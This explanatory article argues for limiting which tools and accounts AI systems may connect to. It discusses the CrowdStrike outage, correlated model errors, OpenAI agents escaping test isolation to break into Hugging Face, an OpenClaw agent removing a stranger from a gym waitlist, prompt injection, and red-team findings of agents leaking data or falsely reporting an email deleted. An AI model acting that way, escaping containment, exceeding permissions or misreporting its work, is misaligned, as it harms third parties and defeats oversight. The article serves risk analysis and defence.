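# Limiting what AI systems may connect to, by capability level

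## What it means to limit an AI system's connections by capability

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It becomes useful, and sometimes dangerous, when people connect it to other things, such as a web browser, an email account, a program that runs the code it writes, or the software that controls a machine. Limiting those connections by capability means deciding which ones a model may have based on how capable it is. A connection that a weaker model has may be withheld from a stronger one, at least until better safeguards exist. The model's developer, a company or utility that uses it, or a legislature can set these limits.

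In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability that the company labels Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That condition matters because without tools and access, Astra would have the same skill but no systems to use it on.

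### The basic terms

Everyday talk about "powerful AI" often doesn't distinguish between capability, affordances, permissions and deployment context. A model's capability is what it can do, regardless of where people use it, and developers measure it with tests. An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access, email or a control panel. A permission is what someone has authorised the system to do through that channel, for example to read but not to write. The deployment context is the task people use the system for and the environment in which it runs.

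Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built a framework on affordances, permissions and deployment context. They use a social media site to illustrate the difference between a channel and a permission. A system may be able to open the site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. Or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site, in which case the permission has no effect until somebody connects it to the site. They illustrate deployment context with a model that transliterates archive documents for an army and a model inside an army's targeting system. Both operate in a military environment, but only the targeting system is a high-stakes use.

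*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses these words differently, counting running code as a capability and the components of the system as affordances. It argues that particular tools make a poor unit of analysis because a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub lets a system both read other people's proposed changes and commit its own. The point about tools is fair, but when deciding what to switch off, it helps to separate the model's skill at writing code from the machine that runs the code, because an operator can disconnect only the machine.

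Capability and connections are harder to separate in testing, because a model's score depends partly on the tools the testers give it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that researchers raised performance on one cybersecurity benchmark as much as twentyfold by allowing tool use and step-by-step reasoning, among other changes. A developer who tests a model without tools and then releases it with them has not measured what the released system can do. It makes more sense to test the model with tools and restrict them afterwards.

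An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose rating how agentic a system is on a scale from 0 to 4. At 0, the system only responds to prompts. At 1, it uses a tool within a single exchange, and a person confirms. At 2, it carries out a plan of several steps, with checkpoints where a person reviews the work. At 3, it operates for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions. At 4, it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. Toh and Jain would apply tighter access rules to a system at 3 or 4 even if its test scores alone did not call for them, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any one malfunction or misuse.

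### One model, three jobs at a waterworks

A limit can apply to the model's capability, to its affordances and the permissions that go with them, or to the number and importance of the places where it runs.

A town water utility buys access to a model. At first, an engineer types questions into it, such as what an alarm code means or how large a pump a hill needs. The model receives only what the engineer types. A wrong answer can cause harm only if the engineer acts on it, and the engineer knows the plant and may well notice the mistake.

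Next, the utility lets the model read the plant's sensor data so that it can monitor pressures and tank levels overnight. This is a new affordance with read-only permission. The model still cannot operate any equipment, but it can now miss a falling tank level that the night shift has stopped checking for, and details of the plant can leak through it.

If a utility allows an AI system to change a pump's setting, a wrong number from the system can raise the pressure in a pipe enough to burst it.

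The harm that one error could cause grew between these steps, although nobody retrained the model and it would score the same on every test.

The pump's controller is an example of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. The utility is critical infrastructure, meaning a system whose failure endangers the public. Other examples are power, transport, hospitals and finance. Governments define critical infrastructure differently. Stix and colleagues note that the EU's cybersecurity directive lists public administration and space among its highly critical sectors, while the American cybersecurity agency leaves out some of the EU's sectors and includes dams and the defence industry.

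The harm an AI system could do through its connections depends on how important the connected equipment is and how many connections there are, as well as on what the system is permitted to do. A bad pump setting matters much more if the pump supplies a hospital than if it feeds a park fountain. If five hundred utilities give the same model the same permission, it may make the same error in many towns.

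Limiting capability itself is the bluntest measure. A developer can offer a smaller model, leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, or try to remove knowledge after training. Researchers disagree about whether the removal methods remove the knowledge or only suppress it, and Shah and colleagues warn that suppression may damage too many beneficial uses to be practical. A model that knows nothing about pumps would be safe but useless to a waterworks, which would lose much less by denying the model write access to the controller.

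Shah and colleagues describe a similar mistake made without malice, in which an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They think it fairly implausible that a mistake would by itself cause severe harm, because industry already uses safety engineering around dangerous equipment. That seems reasonable, but by severe harm they mean harm to humanity as a whole, and a town losing its water falls far below that threshold. The argument also depends on the model being unable to change the precautions. For example, an automatic cut-off protects the pipe only if the system that sets the pump cannot also reset the cut-off.

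### The dials

Developers and operators have a number of separate settings to turn, and most of them have positions between off and fully on.

- Live internet access. A model can do without it, work from stored copies of web pages, or reach only a short list of approved sites.
- Running code. Code that a model writes is only text until a computer executes it. Stix and colleagues observe that a system with permission to execute arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge, so that in practice the human is no longer in the loop.
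- Credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and account rights that let a system act in somebody's name. Control over the creation of cloud accounts is an especially generous grant, since a system could use it to allot itself computing resources or raise its own privileges.
- Contact with other agents. A system that can send prompts to other AI systems can pass work on to them, and errors too.
- The number of users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a few selected customers on a hosted service, where the developer can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption if a problem turns up.
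- Control of physical equipment. Between read-only access and full control there is what engineers call a shield, a separate check that every action must pass before it takes effect. Shah and colleagues cite an AI system for cooling data centres whose operators used one, among other measures, to keep the building within safe limits.

The risk of a connection depends on what else the system can do. Running code on an isolated machine carries fairly little risk, as does reading the web without being able to log in anywhere. But a system that can run code, reach the internet and use an administrator's password can do things that none of the three would allow alone. An operator who approves connections one at a time can therefore end up allowing a combination that nobody considered.

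All of this assumes that someone still controls the system. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, does not. Toh and Jain write that once a copy is released, the developer can no longer monitor its use, limit its rate, update its safeguards or revoke access to it. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one such model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. Whoever runs the copy decides what to connect it to, though the operator of an outside system can still refuse the connection, as a waterworks could for its pump.

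### Thresholds and stages

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Shah and colleagues place it where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Companies build their safety frameworks on such thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level.

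A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of the harm someone will accept. With invented figures, the limit might be a one in ten thousand chance per year that the system leaves 100,000 people without water. At the waterworks, a capability threshold treats all three jobs alike because the same model, with the same scores, does them all. A risk threshold would allow the model to answer questions but might well keep it away from the pump. However, applying a risk threshold requires estimating the probability of a rare accident, which is much harder than getting a test score.

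Staged deployment means releasing a system first with fewer users, tools or permissions, and expanding these as evidence comes in. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe first releasing a version of a model with weaker capabilities or fewer affordances, such as tool use. The developer then identifies misuse, gathers data, checks whether the safeguards work in practice, and fixes any problems it finds before releasing a more capable model to a wider audience. Where the concern is harmful mistakes, the researchers suggest testing in settings with gradually higher stakes, as makers of self-driving cars do.

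Releasing AI systems in stages predates today's agents. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms along the way. OpenAI was staging capability, whereas a waterworks that gave the same model read access in spring and write access in autumn would be staging permissions. Both approaches depend on keeping later stages closed until they are due. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

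Experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) liked that a small release gives early warning and leaves time to adapt safeguards. Some doubted that it would catch risks that emerge only at larger scale or with more varied users, and others remarked that a malicious user can wait for the full release. The doubt about scale is harder to answer, because a utility that runs a model at one pumping station for a month without incident learns something about that station but little about what happens when five hundred stations run the same model.

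### Limits before release, and beyond the customer

A developer can restrict a model long before releasing it to the public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates internal deployment, for the developer's own use, from external deployment to the public or to private customers. Research, when the developer trains and tests the model, comes before both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns sealed-off test environments to research, behavioural tests and close monitoring to the start of internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale to external deployment.

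Research can be risky even though no customer is involved, because developers deliberately test dangerous abilities, sometimes with the safeguards turned down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests of this kind, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined the other workloads one by one, at what it calls great cost and delay to its research.

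Nobody had instructed those agents to target Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had not chosen to let them in. A waterworks that has never bought an AI product could be in the same position. Suppose its engineers can adjust the pump from home, through a login page on the internet. An agent with internet access and enough skill to get past the login could adjust the pump too, even though the utility decided not to give any AI that ability. Developers can reduce that danger by keeping their most capable models off the live internet or closely monitoring what they do there. But developers can do nothing about a downloaded model on a stranger's computer, so the utility also has to take its controls off the internet or protect them much better.

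The cases from 2024 to 2026 bear on three questions: why limit connections at all, what to limit at each level of capability, and how to set the levels. Every connection an operator withholds makes the system less useful, as Stix and colleagues concede of their own framework, and they think the economic and strategic incentives to grant broad access may grow as systems improve. Anyone arguing for limits therefore has to point to a harm that justifies the lost usefulness. One of the most instructive examples of such harm, from July 2024, began with a faulty update to ordinary security software.

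## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the argument that wide deployment is itself dangerous

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company whose Falcon software watches business computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small update for the Windows version of Falcon, and computers around the world began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than one per cent of all Windows machines.

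Airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off the air, and some people could not reach their banks or health services, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Hospitals had to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The estimate does not cover smaller firms or companies outside the United States. Microsoft explained that so few machines could do so much damage because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

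### How one file stopped 8.5 million computers

Falcon's main program changes only when CrowdStrike issues a new release. Between releases, the company helps Falcon recognise new kinds of attack quickly by sending out small files of patterns, which Falcon compares with what the computer is doing. In February 2024 a new release introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that supplied the data filled in only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the test patterns and the first real ones accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never read it. One of the patterns sent on 19 July specified a value for that field, so the program tried to read a 21st input, ran past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed.

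When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps running. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early during start-up so that it can catch malicious software that starts later. When that part crashed, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by the times given in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. GeekWire described how someone had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* noted that this had to be done by hand unless an organisation's administrators could automate it. Many systems were back within hours, and by 29 July about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon were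 online again. That is close to full recovery, since the number normally varies by about one per cent from week to week.

Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the pattern files as separate from them. The faulty part could not plan, learn or write a sentence, and it would score zero on any test of AI capability, so a limit based only on capability would never have applied to it. It did its damage because it ran with deep privileges on so many important computers, and because one company could change every copy within minutes.

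CrowdStrike now releases each new pattern file in stages, and customers can choose when and where to accept it. Staging would very probably have caught the July file, because the crashes began almost at once. But a trouble-free trial is weak evidence about faults that appear only when something later triggers them. Staging would not have caught the mistake in the February release, which caused no harm on customers' computers for months, until the July file triggered it.

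### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose 10,000 waterworks each have a control system that fails with probability 0.001 a year. If they fail independently, about 10 fail in a typical year (10,000 × 0.001), and the chance of more than 30 failures in a year is below one in ten million.

Now suppose that all 10,000 waterworks run the same software, and that they can fail only through a single fault in it, again with probability 0.001 a year. The expected number of failures is still 10 a year, but now all 10,000 waterworks fail together about one year in 1,000, and none fail in the other years.

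The manager of any one waterworks sees no difference between a shared fault and independent ones, because the site is equally likely to fail either way. The difference matters to the country because neighbouring utilities can lend water tankers and engineers when ten sites fail at different times, but have none to spare when every site fails on the same morning. If harm grew with the square of the number of sites down in a year, the shared fault would cause about 900 times as much expected harm as the independent ones.

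Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure: many units failing together because they share the same fault. The simplest way to calculate it is the beta-factor model. The beta factor, β, is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause common to the whole group. In the definition given by PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, every unit in the group fails when the common cause occurs. For the 10,000 waterworks the model gives these results:

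| Beta factor | Expected failures a year | Failures in a year without the common cause | Chance that the common cause takes out all 10,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The all-or-nothing assumption is crude, since computers that were off during the 78 minutes in July 2024 never received the bad file. But the model shows why backups can add less protection than expected. If two controllers fail independently, each with probability p = 0.001, both fail with probability p², or one in a million. With a beta factor of 0.1, the probability that both fail is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)², or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Adding a third controller of the same kind hardly lowers it, because the common cause disables all three.

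### From security software to AI models

The argument that wide deployment of AI is dangerous in itself applies this arithmetic to language models:

1. A few companies make most of the models that people use, so thousands of organisations run copies of the same one.
2. Copies of a model share its faults.
3. Organisations give models deep privileges to make them more useful.
4. Errors spread quickly. A company that hosts a model can change it for every customer at once, and an agent can take many actions before a person looks.
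5. Organisations come to depend on the model, which makes it costly to withdraw. A utility that no longer has a night shift may do as much harm by switching the model off as by leaving it on, a condition close to what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability".

Wide deployment can be dangerous even if a model is not exceptionally capable and has no goals. Capability matters indirectly, because people connect more useful models to more things.

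The comparison with Falcon overstates one risk and understates another. Ten thousand copies of a language model, each reading different sensors, are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same minute unless something triggers it everywhere, such as a new version of the model installed overnight, a heatwave that puts every power grid into the same unusual state, or a misleading text that an attacker sends to all of them. But while a crashed computer is obvious, a slightly wrong pump setting might go unnoticed for weeks.

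An obvious reply is that all this is ordinary cyber risk and needs no special rule for AI. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024, made a version of this argument about American infrastructure. It classed recent attacks, such as the 2021 Colonial Pipeline hack that led to queues at petrol stations, as cyber risks that are not specific to AI. It questioned whether a special AI rule makes sense compared with security rules that cover every technology. It also objected that American policy defines critical infrastructure so broadly, including casinos and perfume makers, that three of its 16 sectors account for over half of the economy. A rule meant for power and water could end up covering most businesses.

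The 2024 outage supports this reply. Staged updates and fewer privileges make sense for any software, and a rule about AI would not have prevented an outage caused by a pattern file. But Mercatus Center also conceded that AI may make matters worse, since weaknesses in a general model can pass into the specialised systems that people build from it, and repairing them may mean retraining. General security rules also assume that software does roughly what its maker designed it to do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported on an Australian whose AI assistant, asked to book a place in a sold-out fitness class, carried out what it called the country's first known autonomous AI hack. If millions of people use the same assistant for similar tasks, a tendency to break into systems is a shared fault too.

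### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Utilities could protect themselves by buying models from different companies, but only if those models make different mistakes. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system or very similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same errors.

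In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used public results from two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and one called Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average on the Hugging Face questions and 60 per cent on Helm. Random choices would have matched 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Pairs from the same company matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for a shared company or design, which makes it harder for buyers who want accurate models to get diversity as well.

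Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm picks a model at random, uses it to rank the same applicants, and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When language models did the ranking, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the rejections were errors.

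The same difficulty affects other measurements. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) took up this problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Their doubts carry some weight because Raghavan helped found the field and Garg had worked on the leaderboard study. Even two models with nothing in common tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. When the researchers added an estimate of each question's difficulty to the analysis of the two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

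However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a second experiment showed why that is a weakness. They trained 40 prediction programs of one simple type on census data, so the programs were likely to behave alike. The programs seemed independent when compared only with one another, because the method treated any case they all got wrong as hard. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added programs of other types. The method can therefore miss a monoculture, and the researchers could not say which explanation was right for Helm.

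If every model on the market misreads a rare alarm because the alarm is hard to interpret, water utilities will all get it wrong together, just as they would if they all used one company's flawed model. The cause matters to them mainly because it changes the remedy. Switching to another supplier helps against a quirk of one company's models, but not against a case that is hard for all models.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails at once by giving 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent, so comparing models two at a time will underestimate the risk of a general failure. With so few such problems, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 8 per cent. A mistake in the answer key would also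 make it look as if every model had failed.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a beta factor, the share of failures common to all reviewers, of about 0.46 for AI systems that check one another's work, when they are built on models from seven vendors and each misses 10 per cent of errors. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, the expected range is 0.005 to 0.05 when engineers deliberately use diverse programmable devices. At 0.46, a second reviewer cuts the missed errors from 10 per cent to about 5, whereas an independent one would cut them to 1. Adding more reviewers could never bring the figure below 4.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that a shared blind spot always defeats every reviewer, so 0.46 is an upper limit.

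A utility that combines three models' answers by vote also depends on the program that counts the votes, which can itself fail. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each, and took a majority vote. For the chemicals with two or more statements, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs, the best in none, and the vote in one. Voting protected users from the risk of picking a weak model but did not clearly beat the best one, and nine chemicals are too few to settle the matter. The researchers also calculated that if the vote-counting program failed on 5 per cent of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle-ranked model.

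Using a diversity of suppliers is therefore worthwhile, but it adds less safety than their number suggests. Fallbacks that don't rely on AI look more promising. A mechanical relief valve or an engineer who can run the plant by hand shares no training data with a language model. Such fallbacks may well protect against a sudden outage better than limits on connections do, because they work whatever the cause. But keeping them ready means paying for staff and drills that look like waste in each of the 999 years without an outage.

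### The argument from numbers

Many copies of a model could also do harm on purpose. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems would not need to be smarter than people to overpower them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If so many copies shared a hostile aim, they could earn money, recruit human helpers, break into computers and set up machines of their own.

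The estimate of how many copies could run depends on how much computing the training takes, so a smaller training run would mean fewer copies. The copies would also have to pursue the same goal. Their common training makes that more likely than it would be among the same number of people, though copies working for different customers have different instructions. The copies would also need connections to other systems, so the argument that their number is dangerous is also a reason to consider that number when deciding what a model may connect to.

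Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used a similar picture. Quartz described his January 2026 essay as imagining millions of coordinated AI systems in a data centre, each smarter than a Nobel laureate. In September he gave a more specific warning, prompted by the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July and their break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had worked as a group, and some sacrificed themselves for its success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the economic damage was minimal but argued that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

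Amodei's main remedy is to slow the growth of AI capabilities and place outside evaluators inside the companies. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the head of OpenAI also wanted a slowdown. The warning is a forecast by someone who has access to unreleased models and a commercial interest in selling them. It covers March to September 2027, so events have not yet tested it.

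Ortutay (2026) asked other experts about the incident for the Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the isolation around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. If they are right, the incident is weaker evidence of the models' power than Amodei suggests. It does not weaken the case for limiting connections, because the isolation was such a limit and it failed. Lax isolation and powerful models could also both have contributed, since isolation that contains a weak agent may not contain a strong one.

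John Thickstun of Cornell University doubted that a takeover could happen soon, because the best current models need huge data centres and few places in the world could host an escaped copy. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, replied in effect that a system could rent computing from a cloud provider that did not know its customer was an AI. Thickstun's point is a strong objection to the idea of a model copying itself onto millions of ordinary computers. It is weaker against a botnet, because the hijacked machines need only run simple malicious software while the model directs them from a few data centres. It does not apply to Karnofsky's argument, in which the copies run on the developer's own hardware.

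Ortutay also pointed out that a company like Google can strengthen its defences against such attacks, while schools, hospitals and water treatment systems may need years to patch their software.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Independent failures sometimes happen in the same week by chance, and they are hard to tell apart from failures with a common cause without an investigation.

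AI did play an indirect part in at least one of these outages. AI systems have been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations have been rushing to install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. A rushed fix can break something else, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of patching. CrowdStrike also sent out its pattern files quickly to keep up with new attacks. An organisation that tests each patch for a week is less likely to have an outage like the one in July 2024, but it remains exposed to a known flaw during that week.

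## OpenClaw: ordinary models connected to private accounts on a large scale

CrowdStrike's software had deep access to computers because companies bought it and their IT departments installed it. In early 2026 many individuals gave language models similar access by installing OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw works with an existing model that the user picks, such as Anthropic's Claude. It sends the model messages and carries out the actions in the model's replies.

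Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). By the time Scientific American's *OpenClaw* appeared early in 2026, the agent had gone viral and had just dropped the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. It had about 247,000 stars on GitHub by early March and about 388,000 by late August. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. There is no reliable count of installations, because anyone can copy the code and run it privately. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after the project, has published a weekly figure for new agents without defining what counts as one.

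### What the agent could reach

The owner gives the agent orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and the agent can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check in for a flight. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent on a personal computer has access by default to every file, credential and service on the machine. OpenClaw prompts the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, so the agent can act while its owner is asleep. The agent can also rewrite the files that hold its instructions.

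Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenClaw, unlike a normal app, chooses when to use these skills and how to chain them, so a small permissions mistake can grow into a larger problem.

Security specialists worried most about agents that combined access to private data, a way to communicate with the outside, and exposure to text from strangers. An expert in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) called this combination the "lethal trifecta" and said the agent had all three. A stranger can hide instructions in an email or a web page, a trick known as prompt injection, and the agent may follow them and send out private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, so it matters that OpenClaw users tended to grant them together.

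### Exposed machines, bad add-ons and a gym class

OpenClaw's control program is meant to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but many copies were open to the whole internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, attributes this to faulty configuration, cloud hosting and sometimes the user's own choice. Adversa AI, a security company, cites Censys scans in which the number of publicly reachable installations rose from roughly 1,000 to over 21,000 in under a week. Later counts disagree too widely to be of much use, and a reachable installation has not necessarily been broken into. A flaw reported in early February let a malicious website take full control of a user's agent, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

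Attackers could also get in through add-ons, which anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish in the official registry, ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 230 harmful add-ons between 27 January and 1 February, many of them posing as tools for cryptocurrency trading or social media.

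Estimates of how many add-ons on the ClawHub registry were malicious vary widely. According to Immersive Labs (2026), the security firm Koi first identified 341 among about 2,800 (12 per cent), and later 824 among about 10,700 (8 per cent). Another firm, Snyk, found 76 with malicious payloads among roughly 4,000 (2 per cent). The firms probably used different criteria. A single account had published at least 314 malicious add-ons, which suggests that a few people were responsible for many of them. None of these counts gives the number of victims.

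Agents also did things their owners had not wanted. One sent hundreds of unwanted messages after its user connected it to iMessage. The Australian fitness-class incident that Axios reported in August also involved OpenClaw. The user, whom Information Age calls Andrew, had the agent book his morning workouts. It got around the gym's limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The agent found that the gym's system did not check who was cancelling a booking, and it removed a stranger from the queue. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, noted that the agent could not undo the removal.

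### Twenty researchers against six agents

Shapira and colleagues tested how OpenClaw agents behave under pressure. They set up six agents and had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, where its owner and other people could message it. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights.

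The paper describes eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the attacks did not work as planned. Among the failures:

- A researcher who did not own the agent pleaded urgency and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the request.
- An agent refused to give out a Social Security number, but when somebody asked for the whole email it sent everything, including the number and the bank details.
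- Asked to delete an email containing a secret, an agent with no tool for deleting emails wiped its own mail set-up and reported success. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.
- An agent spotted an impostor using its owner's name in one channel, but accepted the same impostor in a new private channel and deleted its own memory files on request.
- Two agents with instructions to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days.

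The agents also resisted several attacks. One turned down more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake system commands. Another refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher framed the request. In one case, without prompting from the researchers, an agent warned another that somebody was trying the same trick on both of them.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of what can go wrong and did not estimate how often it does. Several people tried the impersonation and failed before someone succeeded. The paper rates the agents on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. The agents took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, but had the understanding of level 2. A level 3 system can recognize that a task is beyond it and hand over to a person, which these agents could not do reliably.

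In a post on its security record, OpenClaw objected that Shapira and colleagues had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad powers and then written as if every user had this setup. It added that each agent is meant for one trusted person, so anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its access. The first complaint is partly fair, since few owners would hand out administrator rights and invite twenty people to attack their agents. But the researchers kept their agents on separate machines without anyone's personal files, which is more isolation than a default installation on a laptop provides. Keeping strangers out is also difficult in practice, because an agent that reads its owner's email receives text from them even if only the owner gives it orders.

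### Was it the model or the access?

One way to separate the two is to imagine the same access with a weaker model, and then the same model with less access.

An intruder who reaches the control program of an exposed installation can get whatever the agent can get, however capable the model is. The model's capability also matters little for many of the malicious add-ons, which used instructions that tricked people into installing ordinary password-stealing software.

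The agent leaked the emails because it had access to them and used poor judgement. A more capable model might have noticed that the person asking should not have the bank details, and so done less harm. But even an agent with poor judgement could not have leaked those details if it had access only to a mailbox for newsletters.

In the gym case, by contrast, the harm came mostly from what the model could do. A weaker model would probably have reported that the class was full. The agent needed only the internet and its user's booking account, which any assistant needs to book a class, so taking those away would have made it useless for the job. Requiring Andrew to approve each action might have helped, and so would a booking system that checked who was cancelling.

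Most of the reported problems seem closer to the first kind. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of reported OpenClaw security failures, sorted the underlying weaknesses into standard categories. Access problems, such as weak authentication and excessive privileges, made up 35.3 per cent, and exposure of data such as keys and chats another 18.4 per cent. Injection accounted for 16.7 per cent and the execution of untrusted code for 11.7 per cent. These figures count weaknesses and don't measure the damage they caused. The access category also includes agents that overstepped their permissions, which is partly due to the model.

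### Why capability thresholds did not apply

Developers' capability thresholds did not stop any of this because they concern severe harm, and the models involved were already public and below the level at which a developer would have withheld them. The programmer Willison (2026) identified the model in the gym case as Opus 4.6, which also ran two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Noticing that a gym's website lacks a basic check takes far less hacking ability than the level OpenAI labels Critical. If a model had crossed a threshold in another field, such as biology, the extra safeguards would have covered biology and not whose inbox it could read.

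Lowering the thresholds wouldn't have been a good solution either, because a threshold low enough to cover a model that might forward an email to the wrong person would cover nearly every useful model.

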